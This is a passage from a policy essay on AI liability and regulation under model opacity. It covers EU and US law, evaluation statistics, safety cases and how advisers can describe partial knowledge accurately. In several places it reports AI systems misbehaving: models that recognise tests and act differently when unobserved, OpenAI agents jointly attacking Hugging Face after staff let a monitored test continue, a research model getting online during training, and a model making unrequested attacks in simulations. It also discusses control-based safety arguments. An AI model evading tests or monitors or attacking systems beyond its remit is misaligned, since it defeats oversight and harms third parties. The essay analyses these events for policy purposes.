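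The claimant may face another obstacle, because the directive does not treat information itself as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the older law, that printing dangerously wrong health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. It is still unclear whether a chatbot's bad advice is more like a newspaper column or a software fault, and the answer may matter more to the claimant than opacity does.

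A company that believes AI is unknowable would turn to the development-risk defence. Under this defence, a company escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was on the market or under the company's control. If nobody could know anything about what a model will do, every developer would have this defence for every harm.

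The defence is narrower than that for two reasons. It depends on the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so a company cannot use it to excuse tests it failed to run or research it failed to read. Courts have also refused it to companies that knew a fault existed but not which items had it. In 2001 an English court denied it to suppliers whose blood had infected patients with hepatitis C, because they knew some bags carried the virus but could not tell which. Germany's highest civil court had reasoned similarly in 1995 about mineral water bottles that exploded because of undetectable cracks.

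Those rulings applied the older directive, and courts elsewhere need not follow the English one. But if courts keep to their reasoning, a chatbot maker that knows its model sometimes gives dangerous drug advice could not escape liability by showing that it could not have predicted the particular answer. The defence might still work for a new kind of failure that no existing test would have revealed, such as a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model detects no sign of testing. As alignment researchers publish better auditing methods, the defence will cover fewer failures, because those methods become part of the knowledge against which courts judge the company.

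The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. Kim describes it as covering fault-based claims, alongside the strict liability of the product rules. It would have let courts presume, in some circumstances, that a company's fault had led to an AI system's harmful output, though each country would still have decided what counted as fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The product directive covers only death, injury, and damage to property and personal data, so someone who loses money because an AI system wrongly rejects a loan application can't use its presumptions and has to rely on national law.

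### The American debate in late 2026

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has attacked the idea that opacity excuses AI developers. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, paraphrased him as saying at a Senate hearing on 30 September that companies should not be able to claim their products are out of control while avoiding responsibility for the harm. His own phrase was "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us". The principle is sound, but it is a less accurate description of what companies have argued in court, because their defences in the well-known cases were about speech, warnings and users' conduct.

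Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, then announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk reports that it would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack, and failed to use reasonable safeguards. People who run agents would be liable if they did so knowingly and the agent recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers' liability would depend on what they knew or had reason to know about an agent's abilities, which are the kind of thing evaluations measure well, and they wouldn't need to have foreseen a particular attack. The words "had reason to know" also cover a developer that avoided testing. A court would still have to decide which safeguards were reasonable, and the Hand formula would be a natural place to start.

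The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law. According to Eastland, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argue that liability would work better than new rules. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On 9 October his Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on AI, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may not be strong enough. If opacity defeated liability claims, the administration's approach would leave very little to hold developers accountable, so people who oppose new regulation have a particular reason to want the opacity defence to fail.

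New Jersey legislators are considering a much stricter rule. Assembly Bill A5607, introduced on 5 October, would classify chatbots as products and make a provider liable for any injury a user suffers from using its chatbot, even if the provider took all reasonable care. As The Legal 500 points out, the state's existing product liability law requires proof of a defect and gives companies several defences, and it is unclear whether the bill would keep that requirement or those defences. The bill would also cover businesses that only put a chatbot on their website, so an airline in Air Canada's position would count as a provider. By 10 November the bill had cleared one committee and was pending in another.

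Foreseeability would hardly matter under A5607, and opacity would matter mainly in proving that the chatbot caused the injury. Bathaee objects to strict liability, arguing that people cannot take precautions against what they cannot foresee. But a company can limit what its system may do, monitor it more closely, run fewer copies or buy insurance without foreseeing any particular failure. Bathaee's own proposal assumes this, since it would make liability for autonomous systems depend on how transparent they are, what limits their makers set, and how vigilantly people monitor them.

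A better objection to A5607 is that it makes developers pay for the harm their AI causes without rewarding them for the good it does. If a chatbot warns a thousand people about dangerous drug combinations and misleads one, its maker pays for that mistake but earns little from the warnings. Herbosch worries about this imbalance and suggests that insurance schemes or public subsidies could cover part of the cost. He also argues that strict liability is too inflexible for businesses that use someone else's AI, and that their responsibility should depend on how much the developer told them. A company facing A5607 might make its chatbot refuse all medical questions, including those it answers well.

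Politicians who resist new rules mostly give reasons unrelated to how well anyone understands AI. Trump says more restrictions could hold back American technology. At the hearing where Hawley spoke, Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa said the country must keep innovating and not fall behind China, and Senator Rick Scott of Florida repeatedly stressed competitiveness. They were talking about regulation in general, and it is unclear how far they would apply the point to liability. Answering them requires evidence about what liability would cost American developers and how much harm it would prevent, which explaining a model's weights would not provide.

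## Can technical standards be set for systems nobody fully understands?

Liability makes a company pay after its system hurts someone, while a technical standard sets requirements beforehand, either for what the system must achieve or for the steps its developer must take. Opponents sometimes say the science is not ready for AI standards. The best-known statement of that view comes from a 2024 dispute over a California bill.

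### Lofgren, Wiener and the veto of SB 1047

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to test whether a model could cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone create a new pathogen or shut down the electric grid. If it could, they would have had to take reasonable steps to reduce the danger.

Zoe Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress and was then the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, opposed the bill in a letter of 7 August 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that standards, benchmarks and evaluations were "significantly underdeveloped". The bill directed companies to follow guidance from industry and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal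 measurement agency, but she said this guidance did not exist yet. Her most specific objection was that the bill made developers' liability depend on such guidance when they had no standardised evaluation that could confirm with confidence that a model could cause a "critical harm".

Lofgren asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study, and she supported its provisions on research and whistleblowers. She did not say that AI is unknowable or that nobody could ever write standards for it. After the veto she repeated, in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), that rules on AI risk should rest on empirical data and come from the federal government. Her allies mostly took a similar position. The L.A. Area Chamber (2024), a business group, opposed the bill for its "lack of developed technical standards and guidance".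 According to the San Francisco Chronicle (2024), a later letter from several members of Congress went a little further and described methods for *understanding* AI, as well as for regulating it, as in their infancy.

Wiener (2024) replied to Lofgren four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He pointed out that NIST had published a detailed draft in July on the misuse of powerful models, and that the largest developers had already promised the White House and governments meeting in Seoul that they would run such tests. The bill referred to outside standards so that its requirements could change with the field. He added that legislators who insisted on waiting for completely clear standards would never pass anything.

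Wiener and Lofgren were each partly right. A draft is not a standard, and in 2024 experts had no agreed test for whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. But Wiener's bill would have required developers to run tests and take reasonable steps, and courts judge whether people took reasonable care in many fields that have no agreed standard. Lofgren's advice to wait assumed that the science would mature without a law requiring tests, and she gave no reason to expect that. She also wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. That claim is harder to defend now that several developers have added safeguards, in 2025, against help with biological weapons. Her doubts about evaluations have held up better, because models now recognise many of the tests.

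Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it chose which models to regulate by their size and cost (Newsom, 2024). He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security", and that it would apply strict rules to a large model doing something trivial. He also wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Like Lofgren, he called the technology young, but he did not say that opacity made standards impossible.

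### Four kinds of rule

People on both sides of such disputes use "standard" for very different kinds of rules. A mechanism-based standard would require a developer to show how a model works inside, or to prove that it contains nothing dangerous. A performance standard sets results the product must achieve, whatever its inner workings. A process standard sets steps the developer must take, such as testing, documentation, audits and incident reporting. A disclosure rule is the lightest form of process standard, because the developer only has to give information to the public or the government. The table applies each to the chatbot that told a man on warfarin he could take ibuprofen.

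| Rule | Example for the chatbot | What a regulator must know | Current methods that could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism-based | Prove that nothing in the network can lead it to approve a dangerous combination. | How the network's computations produce every answer. | None for a whole model. Tracing and similar tools explain single answers. |
| Performance | Give fewer than one dangerous answer per 10,000 questions about medicines. | What counts as dangerous, which questions resemble real use, and how often the model fails on them. | Large tests on new questions, with pharmacists as graders. These are weaker if the model recognises tests. |
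| Process | Test every new version, keep logs, and let an outside auditor inspect both. | Whether the developer took the steps, and whether such steps catch real faults. | Inspection of records, and trials of auditors on models with planted faults. |
| Disclosure | Publish the test results and report serious errors. | Whether the developer's statements are complete and accurate. | Comparison with internal records, reports from whistleblowers, and repeat tests by outsiders. |

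Opacity rules out only the mechanism-based standard. The performance standard in the table is demanding because of the testing it requires. By the rule of three, the developer would need 30,000 representative questions without a dangerous answer to show with 95% confidence that the system meets it. That is feasible for drug advice but much harder for everything people ask a chatbot, because nobody has written down what would count as a failure in each case.

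Regulators in other industries have often chosen process standards when they could not easily measure results. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer explained why in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). If companies are much alike, a regulator can tell them all to use the same equipment. If the regulator can easily measure the outcome, it can set a target and let companies choose the method. If neither is true, it can make each company study its own hazards, write a plan and keep records that inspectors can check. American meat processors work under such rules. Each plant identifies the points where contamination could occur and monitors them, and inspectors do not need to predict which chickens will carry salmonella.

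Frontier developers fit that last case fairly well, since they know far more about their own systems than any official does. The weakness of process standards is that a company can take every required step and still miss the fault. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff responded to an alert about its agents but let the test continue, so a rule requiring an alert and a response would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

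### Do regulators need a theory of how the model works?

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, computer scientists and legal scholars at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) that the lack of interpretability hinders all current attempts to regulate AI. This is a much stronger claim than Lofgren's.

Stanovsky and colleagues start from products that governments regulate successfully. A crash test is useful because physicists know why cars crumple. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, where the forces are smaller. Drug trials likewise rely on biology. If the right dose depends on body weight, results from patients of one weight apply to future patients of similar weight. In each case a causal theory connects the test to situations that nobody has tested. They say that neural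 networks have no such theory, so nobody can know whether a benchmark of any size predicts what a model will do next.

Their example is a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. The regulator writes a list of safe and dangerous requests, and every dangerous one happens to contain the word "help". The toy learns to refuse requests with that word and passes the test. Then a child asks it to "provide instructions for building a bomb", and the toy complies.

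A careful tester could catch this particular shortcut by rewording the requests, much as researchers found that a classifier was relying on the snow behind the huskies. The argument is right that the tester could not think of every shortcut, but it goes too far in claiming that the size of the test makes no difference. If testers draw requests at random from what children really ask the toy, the rule of three holds whatever the network is doing inside. Testers need a causal theory for conditions the sample left out, such as new slang or an adult trying to trick the toy. Tests without a theory can therefore support limited conclusions about familiar use, but not a guarantee for all use.

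Stanovsky and colleagues also warn about developers who keep changing a model until it passes. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 1% of questions, and the official test has 200 questions. The chance that it passes without an error is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

If the developer submits 20 versions that are all equally bad, and chance alone decides which pass, the probability that at least one gets through is

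1 − (1 − 0.13)²⁰ ≈ 94%

A regulator can defend against this by counting the attempts and retesting any passing version on 200 new questions. A bad version would again have only a 13% chance of passing. Stanovsky and colleagues argue that models have overfitted even to hidden benchmarks, which is a good reason to replace the questions often but not to abandon tests.

The paper still proposes that governments regulate AI, sorting uses by how much harm a malfunction could do. In grave cases, such as medical devices and border control, a person would have to oversee the system and answer for it, however well the model scored. For games or spam filters, makers would attach warning labels like those on cigarettes. The oversight requirement is a process rule, and the labels are a disclosure rule. Oversight also depends on testing more than Stanovsky and colleagues allow. They fear that a human overseer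 may become a "rubber stamp", and the obvious way to check is to insert known errors into the system's suggestions and count how many the overseer catches.

### Medicines whose mechanism nobody knew

Stanovsky and colleagues quote Senator Richard Blumenthal's claim that AI safety is "no different" from the safety of aircraft, cars, drugs and medical devices, and they think the comparison misleads legislators. The philosopher Alex John London made a more careful comparison in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods. Trials showed that such drugs helped, and London would judge AI tools the same way.

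The history of thalidomide supports him, although Stanovsky and colleagues cite it for the other side, as an example of the consequences of acting only after harm occurs. Companies sold the drug for morning sickness around 1960, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of infants. When the US Congress tightened the law in 1962, it required better trials but not an explanation of how a drug works. In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, on condition that patients used contraception and that women who could become pregnant took regular pregnancy tests. Researchers did not identify the protein through which it damages embryos until 2010, so for twelve years regulators used process standards to control a drug they knew was dangerous without knowing how it caused harm.

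Stanovsky and colleagues could reply that regulators knew that taking the drug during pregnancy caused the harm, and so knew whom to protect. Nobody has a comparable list of the situations in which a general-purpose model is dangerous, which is one of several ways the comparison with medicines fails.

Unlike a drug, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested, and then its results describe only how it behaves when it suspects a test. Regulators have faced this problem before with cars. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and the European Union later added road tests to its rules. The equivalent for AI is to monitor real use and build tests from it.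 But Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose and investigators could find and read it, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and its developer may not know how often it does so.

A drug has a stated use, and its trial has to test that use. Doctors may then prescribe it for something else, and David Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that about a fifth of prescriptions from American office doctors were for unapproved uses. But a doctor still decides whether the drug suits the patient. A general-purpose chatbot has no stated use, and nobody makes that decision for its users. This makes a single performance standard for a general-purpose model nearly meaningless. It makes much more sense to set a standard for each product that a company builds on the model. A symptom checker, for example, could face something quite close to a clinical trial.

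A drug such as aspirin stays the same after its trial, but developers update their AI models every few months. A test of one version is weak evidence about the next. OpenAI, for example, found that GPT-6.1 Astra was less well aligned than the version before it. A performance standard for AI would therefore need to specify which changes require new tests.

### Officials and other people are opaque too

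John Zerilli and colleagues compared algorithms with human decision-makers in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). Nobody can inspect the brain of a judge or a welfare officer. People are often unaware of what influenced their decisions, and may sincerely give reasons that had little to do with the outcome. Society still lets them decide important matters and asks them to give reasons that others can examine. Zerilli and colleagues concluded that critics who demand much more than this from an algorithm are applying a double standard.

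Courts have had to oversee institutions whose work they don't fully understand. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) traces how American law has dealt with expert agencies since 1887, when Congress created one to regulate the railways. Agencies need expertise to govern complicated things, but the more expertise they have, the harder it is for judges, legislators and the public to follow what they do. Justice John Paul Stevens once admitted of a technical air pollution case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Courts learned to oversee agencies without redoing their science. They established who was responsible for a decision, required reasons and a written record, and forced agencies to disclose the information behind it.

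That is a process standard for opaque experts, and Caputo acknowledges that it can be slow and laborious. A recent revision of the American limit on fine particles in the air changed one number, but it took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page preamble. Officials who write process standards for AI could easily repeat this and produce so much paperwork that nobody can tell whether a model is safe.

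Caputo's remedy for agencies that use AI themselves could also apply to developers. Each system would have a file recording its purpose, evaluations, monitoring and versions. A sufficiently large change to the model would trigger a new round of scrutiny, a rule that medicines do not need. Judges would defer to an agency because it had audited its system against set standards, rather than simply because it was expert. He also suggests, more speculatively, that interpretability may one day allow checks that are impossible with human officials. Some such checks are already possible. An auditor can give a model the same case a thousand times, changing only the applicant's name, whereas a human official would notice the repetition.

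The comparison with people fails in other respects. An official who passes an exam in tax law can nearly always do simple arithmetic, so a short test reveals a lot, whereas models can do hard things and then fail at easy ones. Stanovsky and colleagues add that the law relies on punishment to deter people and that punishment does not reform an AI system. Punishment can still deter the company, which can then retrain the system. A corrupt official affects only the cases they handle, but copies of one model share its faults, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within days.

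### What states and the EU required after 2024

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study what a workable law would look like. A year after the veto, on 29 September 2025, he signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills. According to the California Legislature's analysis, it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, release transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and it protects employees who report violations. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

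SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law. The state does not tell developers which tests to run or what score to reach, so nobody has to settle the scientific questions Lofgren raised. According to a California Senate press release, the bill writes into law promises that companies had already made. The Brookings think tank describes the approach as starting with transparency and building the evidence for later rules. This is a fairly direct answer to Lofgren's letter, because the reports can supply data she said was missing. Others saw the law as a retreat. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill and that it had lost provisions on safety and liability.

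The limits of SB 53 became obvious within a year. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, and that Wiener called the omission a mistake. The law counted loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it caused death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The drafters had failed to anticipate the kind of incident that came first, and that failure had little to do with how well anyone understood neural networks. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026.

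California's attorney general relied on broader law when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that he accuses the company of public nuisance and unfair business practices, and that he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot". *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that two days after the suit, California published recommendations for further laws, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers.

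New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, works similarly. Large developers must publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026) gives 1 January 2027 as its effective date. Illinois has also enacted safeguards through SB 315.

Some California legislators have tried to establish outside auditing of AI. SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and that certified developers gain some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. Both bills depend on how often auditors find the faults that exist in a model. In AuditBench, the best tool found planted behaviours 58% of the time. That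 rate might justify a closer look at a model, but it hardly justifies protecting its developer from lawsuits.

The European Union goes further than the American states. Since August 2025, companies that provide general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Companies whose models pose systemic risk must also evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, try to make them fail, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. Stanovsky and colleagues are right that the AI Act leaves the tests vague, but the reference to the state of the art also lets the duty tighten as methods improve. Wiener gave Lofgren the same answer.

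Lofgren's worry did come true in another part of the same law, where legislators passed requirements before the standards for meeting them existed. The AI Act sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards that European standards bodies would write. The standards were late, so the Commission proposed postponing the requirements. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028.

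### What Congress has drafted

Senators spent much of 2026 on a federal version. The majority leader, John Thune, negotiated with Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, over a "duty of care" that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. Under one proposal, the commerce secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, that the company could challenge the decision in court, and that the bill would override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

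A duty of care deliberately leaves the science open by requiring developers to do what a reasonable developer would do, so better evaluations raise the standard without a new law. The power to block a release is harder to use. An official needs enough evidence to persuade a judge that a particular model is unsafe, and the developer will hold most of that evidence, so the argument over who runs the tests matters a great deal.

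*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stopped by 29 September. Cruz said the two parties had not agreed on the bill and the committee could not take it up before the election. In November he told reporters he hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Democrats won both chambers and take control in January 2027. As of 4 December, lawmakers had not agreed on the core ideas for a law or on whether it should override state laws, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

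The most developed bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in June. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that it combines independent audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The power over internal use matters because OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the July attack. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws and to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

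Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, described in Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess the companies and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The government could halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, and a federal judge would have to agree. None of the incidents of 2026 did harm on that scale. Evaluators are also unlikely to get clear evidence of imminent danger from a model that recognises their tests, so the government could be unable to use this power until it was too late. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

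Under Anthropic's draft, companies would pay the evaluators directly, but the payment would not depend on the results. Campaigners want the government to keep more control. In a 16 September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked for binding government-set standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that lets states go further.

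Few people in this debate still argue that opacity makes standards pointless, and some see it as a reason to have them. Nat Purser, who works at a research institute that supports compulsory audits of frontier developers, argued for audits by telling AP that as models grow more powerful, "it's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing".

### Safety cases and the danger of false assurance

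In September 2026 OpenAI called for developers to write safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. In Britain, engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft. They suit an immature science because the regulator does not have to specify the right test in advance. The developer has to explain why it believes the system is safe, and others can challenge the weakest step.

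Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), set out four types of argument that a developer of advanced AI could use. For the company whose agents manage hospital networks, they would look like this:

- Inability: the agent could not shut down a network if it tried. Tests of its abilities can support this, but it is unlikely to be true of an agent whose job is to run the network.
- Control: the agent might try, but the software around it would refuse until a person approved. The company can support this by hiring people, or using other models, to get past the software.
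- Trustworthiness: the agent could do it but would not. This needs evidence about how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, which is where present methods are weakest and where interpretability could help most.
- Deference: a trusted AI adviser has judged the agent safe. This moves the whole problem to the adviser.

A developer can make an argument from control for an opaque model because the argument does not depend on explaining how the agent reasons. The argument can still be wrong. Before July 2026, OpenAI could have argued that it had isolated its agents, although its staff had already seen one of them using a message board. A safety case would have helped only if someone had been required to look for such evidence and act on it.

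Critics of weak standards fear that a certificate makes people less careful. Suppose that a standard cuts an agent's failure rate by 30%, and that hospitals, reassured by the certificate, use the agent for twice as many tasks. Total failures then rise by 40% (0.7 × 2 = 1.4), so patients are less safe even though the agent is more reliable. Nobody has measured how buyers respond to certificates for AI, so the size of this effect is unknown. Newsom's phrase "false sense of security" would apply to a poor test at least as well as to a badly chosen size threshold.

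In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft shortly before, but it missed the fault. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. He still wanted safety cases, but shorter and easier to understand, and he proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" so that their writers would look for what could go wrong.

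## How can a policy adviser describe partial knowledge accurately?

The engineers who prepared the Nimrod's safety case claimed more assurance than they had. Advisers can do the same with AI, or they can claim too much ignorance, and either mistake is easy to make in a sentence that leaves out what somebody tested. Anyone who writes such a sentence can check it against seven questions:

- **System:** Which model is it, in which version, and with what software around it? "AI" covers spam filters as well as frontier models.
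- **Property:** What exactly is known or unknown? A model's reasons for an answer, its rate of errors and its response to a shutdown command are separate matters.
- **Method:** Did someone read activations, run an evaluation, audit the model or study logs of its use?
- **Test conditions:** Were the safeguards on, where did the questions come from, and did the model seem to recognise the test?
- **Error rate:** How often did the model fail, and how often does the method get it wrong?
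- **Remaining ignorance:** What could the method have missed?
- **Decision:** What is the claim supposed to justify?

The two halves of the error rate are easy to confuse. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous answers at a true rate p. A grader catches a share s of these and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones. The share of answers that the grader flags is

q = s × p + f × (1 − p), so p = (q − f) / (s − f)

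If the grader flags 2% of answers, catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, the true rate of dangerous answers is (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 1.3%. If it wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones, the chatbot may never have given a dangerous answer. An adviser who reports "a 2% failure rate" without asking about the grader's errors could overstate or understate the true rate.

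The decision determines how exact the other answers have to be. A legislator considering more money for research needs to know only that large gaps remain, but one considering whether hospitals may let an AI agent act without human approval needs to know that agent's failure rate in that setting.

### "Nobody understands how AI works"

Versions of this sentence are common in headlines. SignalFire's *If we don't understand AI, how can we build it?*, a post on the investment firm's blog, cites a New York Times article called "We Don't Really Know How A.I. Works. That's a Problem". Yudkowsky and Soares more bluntly answer "No" in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

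They then explain what they mean with a comparison to Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could state exactly what every number in the program meant. By that standard, "No" is right about large neural networks. But Deep Blue was also AI, so the sentence is false unless the speaker names the kind of system.

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a success. Transluce, an independent research lab, studied a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, that claimed 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Some of the strongest activations were ones the researchers had previously linked to dates, the 9/11 attacks and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky praised the demonstration but added that the same fault would have been trivial to fix in a five-line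 program.

A policy adviser could accurately say, "Nobody can fully explain why a large language model gives the answers it does, though researchers know how it was trained and have explained individual steps behind some answers."

The error rate of such explanations is mostly unknown. Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that Anthropic's papers on sparse autoencoders relied on cherry-picked examples, which cannot show how often a method fails. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that no interpretability finding of the past decade and a half has stood the test of time. One of its examples is feature visualisation, a 2015 technique for working out what makes a single neuron respond, whose reliability is still in doubt. These criticisms are a good reason to ask when somebody last checked an explanation, but they have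 little bearing on tests of a model from the outside, which don't depend on explaining anything.

An accurate description of partial knowledge still supports spending more on interpretability, giving outside researchers access to models, and keeping those models out of decisions where the law entitles people to a full explanation. It does not support the view that inspecting a model is pointless, and to justify a ban, an adviser would also have to argue that the models are dangerous.

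### "AI cannot be controlled"

Speakers use this sentence about products on sale and about superintelligence, which does not exist yet, so an adviser has to say which one is meant. The adviser also has to define "controlled". *We have no science of safe AI*, a report by Janků, Reddel and colleagues for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, suggests asking whether a person can shut a system down or change its objective at any time. It adds that nobody has a standard test for this.

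After one of its research models got online during training in September 2026, OpenAI could say how long its monitors took to raise an alert and how long staff took to stop the run. A regulator could ask every developer for those two figures.

An adviser could defend this statement under questioning: "In July 2026 OpenAI failed to stop about 700 of its agents from attacking another company, during a test with its usual safeguards off. OpenAI says its normal instructions and software can cut such behaviour more than a hundredfold. Nobody has shown that any safeguard would hold against a system more capable than the people overseeing it." The statement needs the words "OpenAI says" because the hundredfold figure comes from the company's own test.

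This change doesn't weaken the argument for a ban until safeguards improve, which needs only the last sentence and the premise that a failure may be irreversible. If anything, it makes clearer the case for requiring human approval of dangerous actions, or for setting a deadline to stop a runaway system. But it no longer follows that AI should be permanently banned because control is impossible, or that rules are futile because no safeguard has any effect.

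### "We have no science of safe AI"

The title of Janků and colleagues' report is much blunter than its contents. They mean that there is no established science of managing AI risks, as there is for aviation and nuclear engineering. They call feedback training, evaluations and interpretability "useful and meaningful", but say that none of them can give strong assurance.

They reach this conclusion with a framework based on safety standards for car electronics, which has three factors. Severity is how bad a failure could be, exposure is how likely the system is to fail, and controllability is how far the user can still control the situation. They think a failure of advanced AI could be more severe than any in aviation or nuclear power. They also think the models are too opaque for anyone to estimate exposure robustly, and that controllability has no standard measure. They conclude that nobody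 has enough information to say how safe an advanced model has to be.

The point about exposure is strong for catastrophes, which nobody can count because they have not happened, but much weaker for dangerous advice about medicines, which testers can count. The report also dates from 2024, when Llama 3.1 was new. Researchers have since run the larger trials on models with planted faults and measured the success rates of several auditing methods. The sentence "No established science can certify that an advanced AI model is safe" would have expressed the argument with five more words.

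Janków's team asks governments for rigorous safety standards, independent research and clear accountability, and the longer sentence supports all three. A lobbyist could quote the title by itself to back Lofgren's objection that AI safety is too immature for standards, although the team wants governments to help the field mature.

Yampolskiy co-wrote the report, which is a little odd because he argues in his own book that controlling advanced AI is impossible. If he is right, the science that the report recommends governments fund could do little more than confirm it. The report is better evidence that present methods are insufficient than that control is impossible.

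### "Developers cannot know what their models will do"

This sentence is true of individual outputs. Amodei made a similar point in his 2025 essay when he wrote that the only way to find a jailbreak is by trying. But the sentence is false of rates, so a better version is: "Developers cannot foresee everything a model will do, but they can measure how often it does a particular thing under particular conditions."

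An adviser who quotes the UK AI Security Institute's figure of 29.2% for unrequested attacks by GPT-6 Astra should add that the exercises were simulated, that OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and that the model may have identified the exercises as simulations.

The adviser should also ask for the number of runs. Fourteen attacks in 48 runs and 1,400 in 4,800 would both give a rate of 29.2%, but the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 18% to 43% in the first case and 28% to 30% in the second. For a company deciding whether to give the model unrestricted access to its network, even 18% is far too high, so the uncertainty would not change the decision. It could matter a great deal to someone ranking two models with close results.

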